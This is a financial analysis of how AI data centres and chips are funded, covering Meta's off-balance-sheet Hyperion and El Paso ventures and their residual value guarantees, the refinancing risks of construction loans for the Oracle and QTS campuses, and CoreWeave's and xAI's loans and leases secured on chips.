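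In this last case, if Meta had no use for the buildings, it would do better to pay the $15 billion and leave in 2033. Renewing would cost $12.3 billion, but it would only postpone the guarantee. If the threshold had dropped to $21 billion by 2037 and the campus's value to $8 billion, Meta would then owe another $13 billion. The guarantee therefore makes leaving expensive but doesn't force Meta to stay.

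The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, and Meta makes its last renewal decision at the end of year 16. If Meta leaves then, the guarantee should still apply, and if it stays, it owes rent until the notes fall due in 2049. The lenders therefore have either a rent commitment or a guarantee from Meta throughout, provided that the threshold keeps pace with the debt. According to MTS, Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, found that it does.

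The starting amounts also suggest that the partners based the guarantee on what the lenders were owed rather than on what the buildings cost. At Hyperion the threshold starts slightly above the $27.3 billion of notes. In the El Paso deal it starts at about $13 billion, which is slightly more than the $12.5 billion of debt but less than the $14 billion the campus will cost to build. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reports that the guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders.

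### Why the guarantee is not a liability

A company that guarantees someone else's loan normally has to record a liability at once, equal to the guarantee's fair value, which is roughly what an outsider would charge to take it on. A one-in-five chance of having to pay $15 billion would mean a liability of about $3 billion.

Gonzales and Drake, the Moody's analysts, point out that US accounting rules make an exception for a residual value guarantee inside a lease. The tenant records a payout only if it is "probable", meaning likely to happen. Meta would have to pay only if it left and the campus was worth less than the threshold. It has concluded that a payout isn't probable and has recorded nothing.

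The renewal rent has to pass the "reasonably certain" test instead. Suppose that Meta sees a 65% chance of renewing in 2033, and a 60% chance that the campus will be $15 billion short of the threshold if it leaves. The accounting would work out as follows:

- At 65%, renewal isn't reasonably certain, so Meta leaves out the $12.3 billion of further rent.
- The chance of a guarantee payment is 35% × 60%, or 21%, so Meta leaves that out too.

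Weighted by probability, the rent would cost Meta $8 billion and the guarantee about $3 billion. Meta would therefore expect to pay about $11 billion after 2033, with none of it on the balance sheet. It will have to pay at least one of these costs, because it must either stay or leave, but neither is likely enough on its own to be recorded.

Gonzales and Drake accept that a guarantee may be worth close to nothing before the tenant moves in, but they worry more about later years. As long as an exit isn't probable, a company doesn't have to update investors on what the guarantee would cost, even if the property's value is falling. Investors might therefore not see a growing expected payout, which would be one of the best early warnings of trouble.

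S&P also leaves the guarantee out of its measure of Meta's debt, for a different reason. It cited "significant headroom between the RVG and a third-party appraisal value" in an opinion quoted in IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), meaning that an appraiser thought the campus would be worth much more than the threshold. S&P said it would keep monitoring the gap and could change its view.

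An appraisal made during a boom is weak evidence of what the campus would be worth if Meta left. Meta is most likely to leave if AI has fallen short of expectations, and a low price is also more likely then, because other possible tenants would have little use for two gigawatts of computing space in rural Louisiana.

The Information reports that S&P's analysts considered the project fairly risky on its own, and that Meta's backing, including the guarantee, reduced the risk. The guarantee therefore supports Beignet's rating but adds nothing to Meta's debt. Both treatments can be correct, just as fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner even though the insurer doesn't expect that particular house to burn down. But an insurer with one very large policy should still set some money aside for it.

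### Does Meta control the campus?

Meta said in its accounts for the first quarter of 2026 that it does not consolidate the venture because it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's performance. It decided that these are the activities involved in remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling buildings.

There is some logic to this. The lease fixes the venture's income for the first four years, so how well the buildings are managed will hardly change it. Meta pays for large cost overruns, which limits how much the venture can lose on construction. The main uncertainty is what the campus will earn once Meta can leave, and someone other than Meta would find the next tenant or buyer.

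Meta considers remarketing the most important activity, but it happens only if Meta leaves. Meta alone decides whether to renew, and if it stays for 20 years, remarketing may not happen until 2049. Meanwhile, Meta runs the construction and the property, and its design choices will affect what the campus is worth to anyone else. S&P accepted Meta's position but conceded that the importance of such a site to Meta's business "is normally a reason to consolidate".

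A defender of Meta could fairly answer that renewing a lease is a customer's decision, whereas the test is about who directs the venture's own activities. But Meta's whole accounting treatment depends on real uncertainty about what happens in 2033. A departure by Meta has to be realistic enough that remarketing matters and renewal is not reasonably certain, yet a guarantee payment must not be probable.

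Meta says it wanted the flexibility of short leases. The venture also differs from a mortgage, which would leave Meta owning the whole campus once it was paid off. If Meta stays for the full 20 years, its rent will have paid off the notes, but Blue Owl's funds will still own 80% of the campus.

The guarantee makes Meta's flexibility to leave less valuable. If Meta leaves when the campus is worth less than the threshold, each dollar of the shortfall costs Meta a dollar, much as if it had owned the buildings and sold them at a loss. Meta therefore keeps most of the risk of a collapse in the campus's value, while Blue Owl's funds would get 80% of any gain.

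Meta's own figures give an idea of the scale. It puts its maximum exposure to loss from the venture at $45.99 billion, made up of:

- $2.37 billion for its existing stake
- $12.31 billion of rent
- about $28 billion for the guarantee
- roughly $3.3 billion that it still has to contribute to the project.

This figure is a maximum, not a forecast. Meta would lose the full amount only if the campus became worthless while the threshold was still at its starting level. However, the figure excludes rent for any renewals.

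Only the $2.37 billion was on Meta's balance sheet at the end of March 2026. The other amounts are in the notes to the accounts, where the Hyperion rent is also a small part of the $182.88 billion that Meta owes on leases yet to start. In 2029 Meta will add a lease liability of about $11 billion to its balance sheet, if the discount rate is 5%. Meta's note on the venture covers the ownership, the leases and the guarantee in some detail but omits Beignet's $27.3 billion of borrowing.

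Critics doubt that flexibility was the main motive. A technology analyst at a large bank told IFR that the hyperscalers "simply want to get the cost of building these projects off the balance sheet". Meta can also report its use of such a campus as rent instead of capital spending, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture to build an El Paso*. Lower reported capital spending has some appeal, because Meta expected to report $125 billion to $145 billion for 2026 and investors were pressing it to show that the money would pay off.

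But IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), an opinion column that is one of the sharpest criticisms of the deal, argues that Meta had no pressing need to keep its reported debt down. Meta could have sold its own bonds at a rate about one percentage point lower than the vehicle's. Unlike Enron, which used vehicles to conceal losses it could not afford, Meta has published the size of its guarantee and could probably have paid for the campus itself.

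Meta's accounting is defensible under the present test, and the critics are right about the economics. Gonzales takes much the same view, telling IFR that the accounting under current rules is "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". A prospective lender to Meta would do best to treat Beignet's notes as Meta's debt and the campus as an asset that could be sold to repay part of it. Meta will pay for the notes through its rent if it stays and make up whatever the campus can't cover if it leaves.

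### What the auditor found

Meta's auditor, EY, gave the company's 2025 accounts an unqualified opinion, meaning it found them fairly presented in all material respects. It also listed the decision not to consolidate the venture as a critical audit matter. EY said auditing that decision was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required" to identify which activities matter most and to assess whether Meta directs them.

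These notices are a result of the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed after it, and Congress replaced the profession's self-regulation with a public board. That board now requires auditors to point out the hardest judgements in an audit when they concern important parts of the accounts. Management still makes the judgement, and the auditor checks whether the contracts and the rules support it.

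EY's notice is good evidence that the decision depended on judgement and that the amounts were large, but not that EY thought Meta was wrong. The words "especially challenging" come from the board's definition of a critical audit matter, so an auditor would use them for any such matter. IFR goes a little too far in calling the notice "a bright red flag" and a sign that the decision was a borderline call.

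IFR is more convincing when it warns that another auditor could reach the opposite conclusion about a similar deal. Two companies with nearly identical contracts might then report debts that differ by tens of billions of dollars. Meta kept its own conclusion in its first-quarter 2026 accounts, and its maximum exposure was almost unchanged from the $45.95 billion it reported at the end of 2025. The FASB's research project and the SEC's call for clearer disclosure, both from spring 2026, concern data-centre financing in general.

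### Deals that followed

CreditSights compares Hyperion with an earlier joint venture that financed Intel's chip factories. The investment firm Brookfield holds 49% of that venture. Intel kept the other 51%, controls the factories and consolidates the venture. Meta's design instead gives the outside investor a large majority and the right to find the next tenant.

Meta used the Hyperion design again in 2026. In March it set aside $1.48 billion of land and unfinished data centres to contribute to another shared project, and in July Meta (2026) announced the El Paso venture with BlackRock. IFR had doubted early that year that Hyperion would become a template, because the accounting was so finely balanced.

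| | Hyperion | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Development cost | $27bn | $14bn |
| Ownership | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | BlackRock funds 80%, Meta 20% |
| Debt | $27.3bn, due May 2049 | $12.5bn, due November 2048 |
| Leases | four years from 2029, renewable up to 20 | four years from 2028, renewable up to 20 |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | about $28bn | about $13bn |
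| Guarantee lasts | 16 years | 16 years |

InternetUA's *Meta залучає $12 млрд на дата-центр* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes similar construction terms, with Meta again covering costs above 105% of the budget. Meta would owe a large payment if it left early, unless a serious accident had delayed the project by more than 18 months. The lenders have no direct claim on the buildings, so they depend even more on Meta's promises. This time Fitch and KBRA also rated the notes, both at AA-, the grade S&P gives Meta itself. S&P again rated the notes A+.

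The El Paso notes sold less easily than Hyperion's. They paid 2.875 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to 金融界's *140亿美元落地得州数据中心园区！Meta(META.US)拉上资管巨头贝莱德(BLK.US)，再掀AI基建军备赛* (2026), while MTS gives 2.25 points for Hyperion. The main test of the accounting will be the audit of Meta's 2026 accounts, the first full audit to cover El Paso.

Meta isn't using this design for all of Hyperion. In July 2026 it said it would expand the campus to five gigawatts and that the estimated development cost had risen to $50 billion. 财联社's *贝莱德拟发逾120亿美元债券 为Meta得州数据中心提供融资* (2026) reports that Meta will own the new part outright, so that part will go on its balance sheet. Owning the new part also makes a departure in 2033 harder to imagine, because Meta would be leaving the rented buildings while running its own next door. When the leases start in 2029, Meta will have to consider that when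 it decides whether renewal is reasonably certain.

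## Construction loans, refinancing and securitisation

Hyperion's notes run until 2049, but most developers build a campus with a much shorter bank loan, then replace the loan with longer debt once the tenant is paying rent, or sometimes before. The tenant's lease doesn't fix the cost of the replacement debt or guarantee that the campus will open on time.

### From an empty site to a construction loan

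A developer first has to pay for land, permits and a grid connection, often with no rent to borrow against. Some lenders fund even this stage. In September 2026 the developer Vantage Data Centers arranged a $2 billion credit facility that it can draw, repay and draw again over five years. A dozen insurers and other institutions provided the facility, which was initially secured by three sites in development, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Vantage's $2 Billion Is Not Backed by Data Centers. Not Yet*.

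A developer can borrow much more once a hyperscaler signs a lease. *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes that hyperscalers often agree to pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. This leaves nearly all the rent for the developer's lenders and owners.

A developer draws a construction loan in stages as it pays its contractors. The loan terms come from two kinds of lending, according to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*. Lenders to projects such as power plants typically set financial tests that the borrower must keep passing, while property lenders often claim spare cash to pay down the loan. The biggest data-centre loans now combine both sets of terms so that both groups will lend. Private credit funds also compete to make these loans, although they typically charge 1.5 to 2 percentage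 points more than banks.

A loan of tens of billions of dollars is too big for one bank. A few lead banks arrange it and then sell parts of it to other lenders, a process called syndication. Mason (2026), in research for S&P Global, points out that this lets smaller banks take part in the boom. If the lead banks have already committed the money, the developer gets its loan even if the sale goes badly, but the lead banks could end up holding more of the loan than they wanted.

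### The Oracle campuses

Some of the largest construction loans depend on Oracle's promise to pay rent. The three financings below come to about $72 billion.

| Developer | Location | Construction debt |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage | two campuses, in Texas and Wisconsin | $38bn |
| Stack Infrastructure, owned by Blue Owl | Project Jupiter, New Mexico | $18bn |
| Related Digital | Michigan | $16bn |

Oracle needs the campuses mainly to supply computing power to OpenAI, its partner in a $500 billion building programme called Stargate. OpenAI pays Oracle, which pays the developers, who pay their lenders. OpenAI expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, even if its yearly revenue grows from $36 billion to $350 billion. The Financial Times reported these figures from an internal presentation, according to 高 in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*.

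OpenAI therefore has to keep raising money from investors to pay its bills. If it couldn't, Oracle would still owe the rent but would need new customers for several very large campuses at once. OpenAI's failure would hurt the developers' lenders to the extent that it damaged Oracle, which S&P already rates only one notch above junk.

JPMorgan led the $38 billion Vantage loan. It costs 2.5 percentage points more than a standard overnight rate, can run for up to six years and was still in syndication in early 2026, according to Project Finance International's *DC deals go short*. Demand weakened as JPMorgan sold the last parts. Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt* quotes a person familiar with the deal as saying that the sale had gone well overall and that both projects were fully funded. The same person admitted that lenders had become wary of too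 much exposure to Oracle.

That wariness makes sense even for a lender that likes each project. A bank that holds parts of the Texas and New Mexico loans and some Oracle bonds has three investments that could all lose money for the same reason.

The New Mexico loan has been harder to sell. About 20 banks provided the $18 billion, and Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025) names Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and Mitsubishi UFJ as the leaders. By September 2026 the sale to a wider group had stalled. 高 reports that banks were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and had kept more of it than planned.

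Selling the whole loan at 90 cents on the dollar would cost the banks $1.8 billion before counting their fees. The developer still has its money and owes $18 billion, but the price affects the next Oracle developer. Suppose a loan pays 6.5% interest and the borrower repays it in full after five years. A lender who buys it at 90 cents on the dollar earns about 9% a year, and has little reason to make a new loan on a similar campus for 6.5%.

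*A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the Dutch bank ING put about $500 million of data-centre loans up for auction in November, including a $25 million piece of the New Mexico loan. But ING has not confirmed the sale, and nobody involved has said that the loans are in trouble. A bank may sell loans simply because it has lent a lot to one industry.

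The Michigan financing was close to completion in April 2026 after lenders tightened their conditions, according to the financial news site Parameter. So the developers building for Oracle have generally been able to raise money, while the banks have had more difficulty selling the loans on.

### What replaces a construction loan

Banks don't usually want to hold a construction loan for decades. Once the campus is finished and the tenant is paying rent, the project is safer, and insurers and pension funds can take over the lending. The developer QTS, which the investment firm Blackstone bought for $10 billion in 2021, has used most of the available forms of longer-term debt.

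One way to borrow is through a private placement, a direct sale of notes to a few investors. QTS raised $1.65 billion this way in 2025 and $800 million in a separate deal, according to 金融界.

A project bond depends on one project, but the borrower sells it to a larger group of institutions, which can trade it among themselves. In April 2026 QTS sold $4.6 billion of bonds for an unfinished campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, where Microsoft is a tenant. Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks, describes the deal as the first bond of its type for a single data-centre project without recourse to the parent company. QTS used the proceeds to repay existing loans, according to Simpson Thacher's *QTS Completes Inaugural Rule 144A Notes Offering* (2026).

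Asset-backed securities (ABS) and commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) are both forms of securitisation, which turns the income from assets into bonds. In a data-centre ABS, a vehicle typically owns several data centres and their leases, and pays noteholders out of the rent. The vehicle can often add buildings and sell more notes later. In a CMBS, a lender makes a mortgage loan on one or more commercial buildings and places the loan in a trust, which sells bonds to investors.

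Both usually divide the debt into layers, or tranches, with different risks. Suppose a vehicle owes $700 million to senior investors, $200 million to investors in a middle layer and $100 million to junior investors. If the tenants leave and the buildings sell for $850 million, the senior investors get everything back, those in the middle layer get $150 million and the junior investors get nothing. The junior investors earn the highest interest for taking that risk.

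CommercialSearch's *Blackstone’s QTS to Secure $870M Refi* describes a securitisation from summer 2026 with up to eight series of fixed-rate notes backed by five campuses. The record for CMBS is a $3.46 billion deal on ten QTS data centres, which repaid a CMBS loan from 2021, according to CoStar News' *AI boom fuels record-shattering $3.46 billion Blackstone data center deal* (2025).

| Form | QTS example | Amount | Security |
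|---|---|---|---|
| Private placement | 2025 | $1.65bn | not public |
| Project bond | April 2026, due 2036 | $4.6bn | one project in Georgia |
| Securitised notes | July 2026, five or seven years | up to $870m | five campuses |
| CMBS | November 2025 | $3.46bn | ten data centres |

The total market is much larger. Bloomberg counted at least $175 billion of US data-centre credit deals in 2025 up to mid-December, without separating the different forms of borrowing (Callanan and Seligson, 2025, *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy*). Hepp's figures for project finance and asset-backed securities, given earlier, add up to about $310 billion of debt outstanding.

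These markets are small next to the Oracle loans. The largest data-centre CMBS of 2025 was QTS's $3.46 billion deal, according to CommercialSearch's *Blackstone's QTS Eyes $2.1B for Data Center Trio*. The Vantage loan, at $38 billion, was about 11 times as large. Scott Wilcoxen, who runs digital-infrastructure banking at JPMorgan, told Callanan and Seligson that data-centre borrowing had outgrown what CMBS, ABS or private project bonds could absorb alone, and that it would take all of them.

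JPMorgan expects the investment-grade market to provide more than $2.1 trillion for data centres over five years, and high-yield bonds and loans to riskier companies to provide about $350 billion more. That assumes investor demand will keep growing. Some investors are already selective about how deals are structured. Michelle Russell-Dowe of the fund manager Schroders says her firm dislikes securitisations whose assets can be swapped every few years, because it is hard to judge what investors will end up owning.

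### Two bonds for Microsoft campuses

Microsoft is a much stronger tenant than Oracle, with the highest possible credit rating. Its off-balance-sheet lease commitments rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, according to the credit-news service 9fin, and its landlords have to borrow to build what it has promised to rent.

The Fayetteville bonds attracted peak orders of $12.5 billion, according to Treasury & Risk (2026), and pay 5.7% interest. Moody's rated them Baa2, the second-lowest investment grade and far below Microsoft's rating. Microsoft has promised to pay rent but hasn't guaranteed the bonds. No principal is due until the bonds mature, according to Proximo's *Blackstone's QTS launches Fayetteville bond refinancing* (2026), so QTS will pay about $262 million of interest a year and still owe the full $4.6 billion in 2036.

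Four months later QTS sold $3.9 billion of five-year bonds for another Microsoft site in Georgia, under the name Project Odyssey. This time it departed from the usual order and used bonds to pay for construction, according to Simpson Thacher's *QTS Completes Inaugural Construction Rule 144A Notes Offering* (2026). The bonds yield 7.228%, according to 鲍, in *科技基建融资代价高昂，黑石QTS以垃圾债利率发行投资级债券，认购达六倍*. Investors offered about $23 billion, roughly six times the amount for sale, compared with an average of 3.8 times for investment-grade bonds in 2026. Yet QTS could lower the yield by only 0.4 percentage points from its opening proposal.

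At Fayetteville's rate, QTS would have paid about $60 million less each year on the $3.9 billion. Part of the difference must be construction risk, since buyers of the Odyssey bonds are paying for an unfinished site. General interest rates may also have moved between April and August, so doubts about AI should not be blamed for the whole increase. The borrowing was still not cheap, even with a strong tenant and plenty of buyers for the bonds.

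### When the new loan is too small

The interest rate matters so much because lenders insist on a minimum level of coverage, as they did at Hyperion. For a borrower that pays only interest until the loan falls due, coverage is net rent (after running costs) divided by yearly interest, so:

Largest loan = net rent / (required coverage × interest rate)

Suppose a developer has to replace a $1.1 billion construction loan on a finished campus that earns $100 million a year in net rent. If lenders require net rent to be at least 1.3 times interest, the yearly interest on the new loan can't be more than about $77 million.

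| Interest rate | Largest new loan | Gap the developer has to fill |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, as at Fayetteville | $1.35bn | none |
| 6% | $1.28bn | none |
| 7.228%, as for Project Odyssey | $1.06bn | $36m |
| 8% | $0.96bn | $140m |
| 10% | $0.77bn | $330m |

At an interest rate of 8%, the developer has a shortfall of about $140 million, even though the building is finished and the tenant is paying in full. Moving from a bank loan at 6% to private credit at 8% could be enough to cause this shortfall, given the extra cost that White & Case reports.

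The owners can put in the missing $140 million or borrow it from someone who will accept a junior claim in return for a higher rate. They can also ask the existing lenders for more time. At 8%, interest on the full $1.1 billion would be $88 million, which the rent still covers 1.14 times, so lenders may well prefer an extension to seizing the campus. If the owners can get neither the money nor an extension, the developer defaults when the loan falls due, even though the tenant is still paying rent.

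If the rent grows by 2% a year for five years before the refinancing, the new loan at 8% can be about $1.06 billion and the gap shrinks to $38 million.

The calculation is also generous because it assumes the borrower pays only interest. If lenders required equal payments that repaid the debt over a 15-year lease, with the same coverage, they would lend only about $750 million even at 6%. Interest-only lenders are therefore relying on the borrower to find another tenant, buyer or lender for the campus when the lease ends.

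The same formula explains why some developers ask to borrow more than a campus costs. If this one cost $1 billion to build, a 6% loan could reach 128% of the cost. Callanan and Seligson heard of a developer asking for 150%, arguing that the building would be worth far more once it was earning rent. Such a loan lets the owner take out its own money early. But at 8% the same campus would support a loan of only 96% of its cost, so the owner might have to put money back.

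QTS had mild trouble refinancing in November 2026. It wanted to raise $800 million privately, partly to replace a five-year bank loan, but raised only about $300 million, so it could not replace as much of the old loan as it had planned. Only $100 million was in seven-year notes, and the rest was another five-year bank loan, according to 金融界's *黑石旗下QTS私募融资缩水60% 仅完成约3亿美元* (2026).

Some investors thought QTS was offering too little interest, and others had reached their limits for lending to it. Blackstone didn't want to pay much more, because investors would then have expected higher rates on its other companies' debt, people familiar with the deal told 金融界. So this was partly the borrower's choice, since it could wait. A smaller developer with a loan falling due might have had to accept the higher rate.

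Investors have been more willing to lend on finished buildings. In July QTS raised $3.25 billion, more than it had first sought, against 12 completed and fully leased data centres, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the lenders.

### The loans due in 2027–29

In research on AI lending published on 27 October 2026, Moody's warned about a large volume of private-credit loans due in 2027–29. It also pointed to private credit's growing exposure to AI and the business ties among the companies involved. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026) summarises the findings. The loans are to borrowers in many industries, so the warning doesn't mean that a large amount of data-centre debt falls due in those years.

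Developers risk needing new loans when many other companies are also looking for them. Callanan and Seligson expected campuses under construction in late 2025 to need refinancing three to five years later, roughly 2028 to 2030. Some developers will therefore be competing for loans in the years that worry Moody's, while the Vantage loan could run until about 2031.

Moody's also warned that delays in construction, power supply, testing or the tenant's preparations can postpone rent payments and make refinancing harder. It wants lenders to check whether a campus is operating and earning cash, because a finished building may still lack power or paying users.

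The big investment firms answer that long leases protect them. Blue Owl's leases generally run for 15 to 20 years, with yearly rent increases. Ares, another large asset manager, signs leases of 12 to 15 years that tenants can't terminate, and the rent rises with inflation. Blackstone reports initial terms of 15 to 20 years for most of its data centres, and says that 96% of its counterparties are investment grade.

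A lender refinancing a campus in 2029 would still have at least ten years of rent to come, which is a good answer to the fear that hyperscalers will leave as soon as AI disappoints. The rent increases would also improve the result of the calculation above.

Long leases offer less protection against a building that opens late, and they can't stop interest rates from rising. "Investment grade" is also a broad label that covers both Microsoft and Oracle, and a 15-year lease depends on the tenant's credit for the full term.

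### Late, unpowered and empty buildings

Interest builds up while a project is late. On the $1.1 billion loan in the example, a year's delay at 6% costs $66 million. If the developer adds that interest to the debt, it has to refinance $1.166 billion, and the gap at 8% grows from $140 million to about $205 million. A cautious developer sets aside a reserve for this, but a long delay can use it up.

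Cleary Gottlieb warns that late completion can also give a tenant the right to terminate the lease, and can put at risk any guarantee added by a hyperscaler. The lender would then lose its best protection when it was most needed. Much depends on which party the contract makes responsible for the cause of the delay.

Oracle is responsible for power at Project Jupiter. In September 2026 it sent the developer a force majeure notice, a formal statement that events outside its control may delay its obligations. New Mexico's land commissioner had rejected part of the project's plans that summer, and *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) attributes the notice to this and other setbacks. Oracle says the project is still on schedule to open in 2028.

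The notice doesn't cancel the lease. One person familiar with it told Reuters that Oracle can't terminate under any circumstances and has to pay the debt costs, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle would pay a lower, development-stage rent for longer, and the full rent would start later but last as long as originally planned.

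The same person said that Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project, which earns 9% during development and is expected to earn about 11% afterwards. Each year of delay would therefore postpone roughly $60 million of Blue Owl's income, a small amount compared with the $18 billion loan. If this account is right, the lenders are well protected against a delay as long as Oracle can pay. The account comes from a single unnamed source, though Blue Owl has said that the notice doesn't change the financial commitments.

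Bonds financing other data centres leased to Oracle fell on the news but recovered part of the loss the same day, according to Peck. Oracle's own bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar.

Other developers may face similar delays, because getting power now takes so long. Cleary Gottlieb reports that projects built in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than three years in 2008. New York State has also paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centres for up to a year from July 2026. A developer that borrows before securing power risks delays even if it has a good tenant.

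If a tenant leaves or never arrives, the lenders can take the campus, but they must then find another tenant or buyer. An older building may need new cooling and electrical equipment for the latest chips, and White & Case warns that tenants may prefer to move to newer, cheaper sites when their leases end.

A data centre's owner can gain from losing a tenant that pays less than the market rate. Bisnow's *Blackstone's QTS Lands $1.5B Loan To Refinance Data Center Properties* describes a Georgia data centre whose single tenant had only 5.2 years left on its lease and was paying nearly 38% less than the market rate. If the tenant left while demand was still strong, QTS could charge the next one about 60% more, but if demand had collapsed by then, QTS might struggle to get even the old rent.

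## Loans and leases secured on chips

Chips go out of date much faster than buildings, so lenders want chip loans repaid within about five years. A chip loan that ran until 2036, when QTS's Fayetteville bonds mature, would by then be secured on ten-year-old processors.

This is the main reason companies finance chips separately from buildings. At Hyperion, Meta buys the chips itself, but neoclouds and AI laboratories often need to borrow for them. They mostly use two designs. A neocloud can set up a subsidiary that borrows, buys chips and earns money from a customer's computing contract. Alternatively, an investor-owned vehicle can buy the chips and lease them to an AI company. Under Nvidia's $500 billion financing plan from August 2026, vehicles would also borrow against computing power and lease it out, according to Fortune (2026).

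A neocloud's customer pays for a working service, so the neocloud has to keep the machines running. But a company that leases chips usually has to pay the rent whatever happens to the chips.

### One CoreWeave loan, step by step

CoreWeave borrows against chips through delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs). The borrower takes the money in stages as it buys equipment, then repays it on a schedule. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives the main terms of DDTL 4.0, which it signed on 30 March 2026.

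The borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, an indirect subsidiary of CoreWeave. It can draw up to $8.5 billion until June 2027, mainly to buy the chips and other equipment needed for a single customer contract. CoreWeave hasn't named the customer, but press reports say it is Meta. According to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a clause-by-clause comparison of seven CoreWeave loans, the loan covers up to 90% of the equipment's cost, and CoreWeave has to pay the rest.

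The subsidiary pledges nearly all its assets to the lenders, including the chips and the customer contract, and its immediate owner pledges the subsidiary's shares. After a default, the lenders could therefore take over the whole business instead of removing the servers.

The customer's payments go into the deal's own account, and the lenders have first claim on that cash. CoreWeave gets what is left, unless a "cash trap" keeps the surplus in the account. Triggers for the trap include a breach that would let the customer terminate the contract and CoreWeave's own bankruptcy. From mid-2027, the subsidiary must also keep its debt service coverage ratio at 1.15 or more.

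Monthly repayments start by mid-2027, site by site, and the loan must be fully repaid by 31 March 2032. CoreWeave left the repayment percentages out of its public filings, but the interest terms give the loan a weighted average life of 3.14 years, which is the average time each borrowed dollar remains unpaid. The subsidiary had drawn $4.6 billion by the end of September 2026. If it draws the rest by June 2027 and then repays in equal amounts, the average will be about 3.1 years, so the actual repayments are probably close to equal.

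The subsidiary can borrow at a floating rate of 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, the standard US overnight rate, or at a fixed rate of about 5.9%. It also pays 0.5% a year on money it hasn't drawn yet.

CoreWeave guarantees the loan only against specified "bad acts", a term that usually covers acts such as fraud or misuse of the borrower's cash. If the customer failed and the chips sold for too little to repay the loan, the lenders couldn't claim the difference from CoreWeave. Cape Fear Advisors finds that CoreWeave guarantees the other six loans, though on DDTL 3.0 it guarantees only one of the two borrowers. All seven loans count as debt in CoreWeave's accounts because it controls the subsidiaries.

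The loans are vulnerable if CoreWeave fails to deliver the capacity it has sold. CoreWeave describes 98% of its revenue as coming from take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay for reserved capacity whether or not they use it, but they owe nothing for capacity that CoreWeave fails to provide. In *CoreWeave*, a second article on the loans, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) points out that Meta can also recover prepayments if events outside CoreWeave's control delay the service for long enough. The lenders are therefore relying on Meta to pay and on CoreWeave, a junk-rated company, to run a data centre. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, a cash trap would protect money already in the account, but somebody would still have to operate the servers for Meta to keep paying.

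### What the loans cost

CoreWeave's first chip loan, in 2023, carried interest at 9.62 percentage points above SOFR, according to the prospectus for its 2025 share listing. SOFR was about 5.3% at the time, so the total rate was close to 15%.

| Loan | Signed or priced | Customers behind it | Points above SOFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 1.0 | 2023 | several | 9.62 |
| DDTL 2.0, riskier part | 2024 | below investment grade | 13.00 |
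| DDTL 3.0 | July 2025 | OpenAI | 4.00 |
| DDTL 4.0 | March 2026 | reportedly Meta | 2.25 |
| DDTL 5.0 | May 2026 | two, below investment grade | 4.50 |
| DDTL 5.5 | August 2026 | contracts of about three years | probably 5.50 |
| New loan | December 2026 | Meta | 3.00 |

The figure for DDTL 5.5 comes from Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%*, which seems to refer to that loan.

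Lenders have become more comfortable with chips since 2023, but part of the fall in borrowing costs comes from better customers. The fairest comparison is between the two Meta loans, where the margin rose by 0.75 percentage points in about nine months. That increase adds roughly $32 million a year to the interest on the new $4.3 billion loan. CoreWeave had no trouble finding lenders. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reports more than $8 billion of orders for the loan.

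In November, before the sale, CoreWeave said the loan's interest margin implied a yield of 7% to 7.5%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Meta's five-year notes paid 5.85%, while CoreWeave's unsecured notes due in 2031 yielded 17.9% and traded at about 74 cents on the dollar. Investors were treating the loan as something close to Meta's debt, and they evidently had serious doubts about CoreWeave.

The two views are compatible because each deal's lenders get that deal's cash first. CoreWeave's noteholders depend on what is left over, and the parent company has many other obligations. CoreWeave's total debt rose by $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and Cape Fear Advisors traces only about $8 billion of that to the subsidiaries. The rest was mostly notes sold by the parent and credit from equipment suppliers. The group's principal due in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11 billion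 in one quarter.

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company would not sell more unsecured debt at current yields and didn't need to. It expects customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over three months. That could well be enough for a while, but it makes CoreWeave depend even more on delivering on time.

### The chips that xAI rents

The AI laboratory xAI, owned by SpaceX since February 2026, rents many of its chips from vehicles managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners. Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI’s Second Data Center* (2026) announced one such deal, for $5.4 billion of equipment including Nvidia's GB200 chips.

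*VCI Asset Holdings 2*, a summary for investors from the investment firm Apollo, explains how the vehicle was funded. Investors led by Valor put in $1.9 billion of equity, and a group led by Apollo lent $3.5 billion at 7.375%, due in February 2031. The vehicle bought the chips from the manufacturer and leased them out for five years. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant also pays for insurance, maintenance and taxes.

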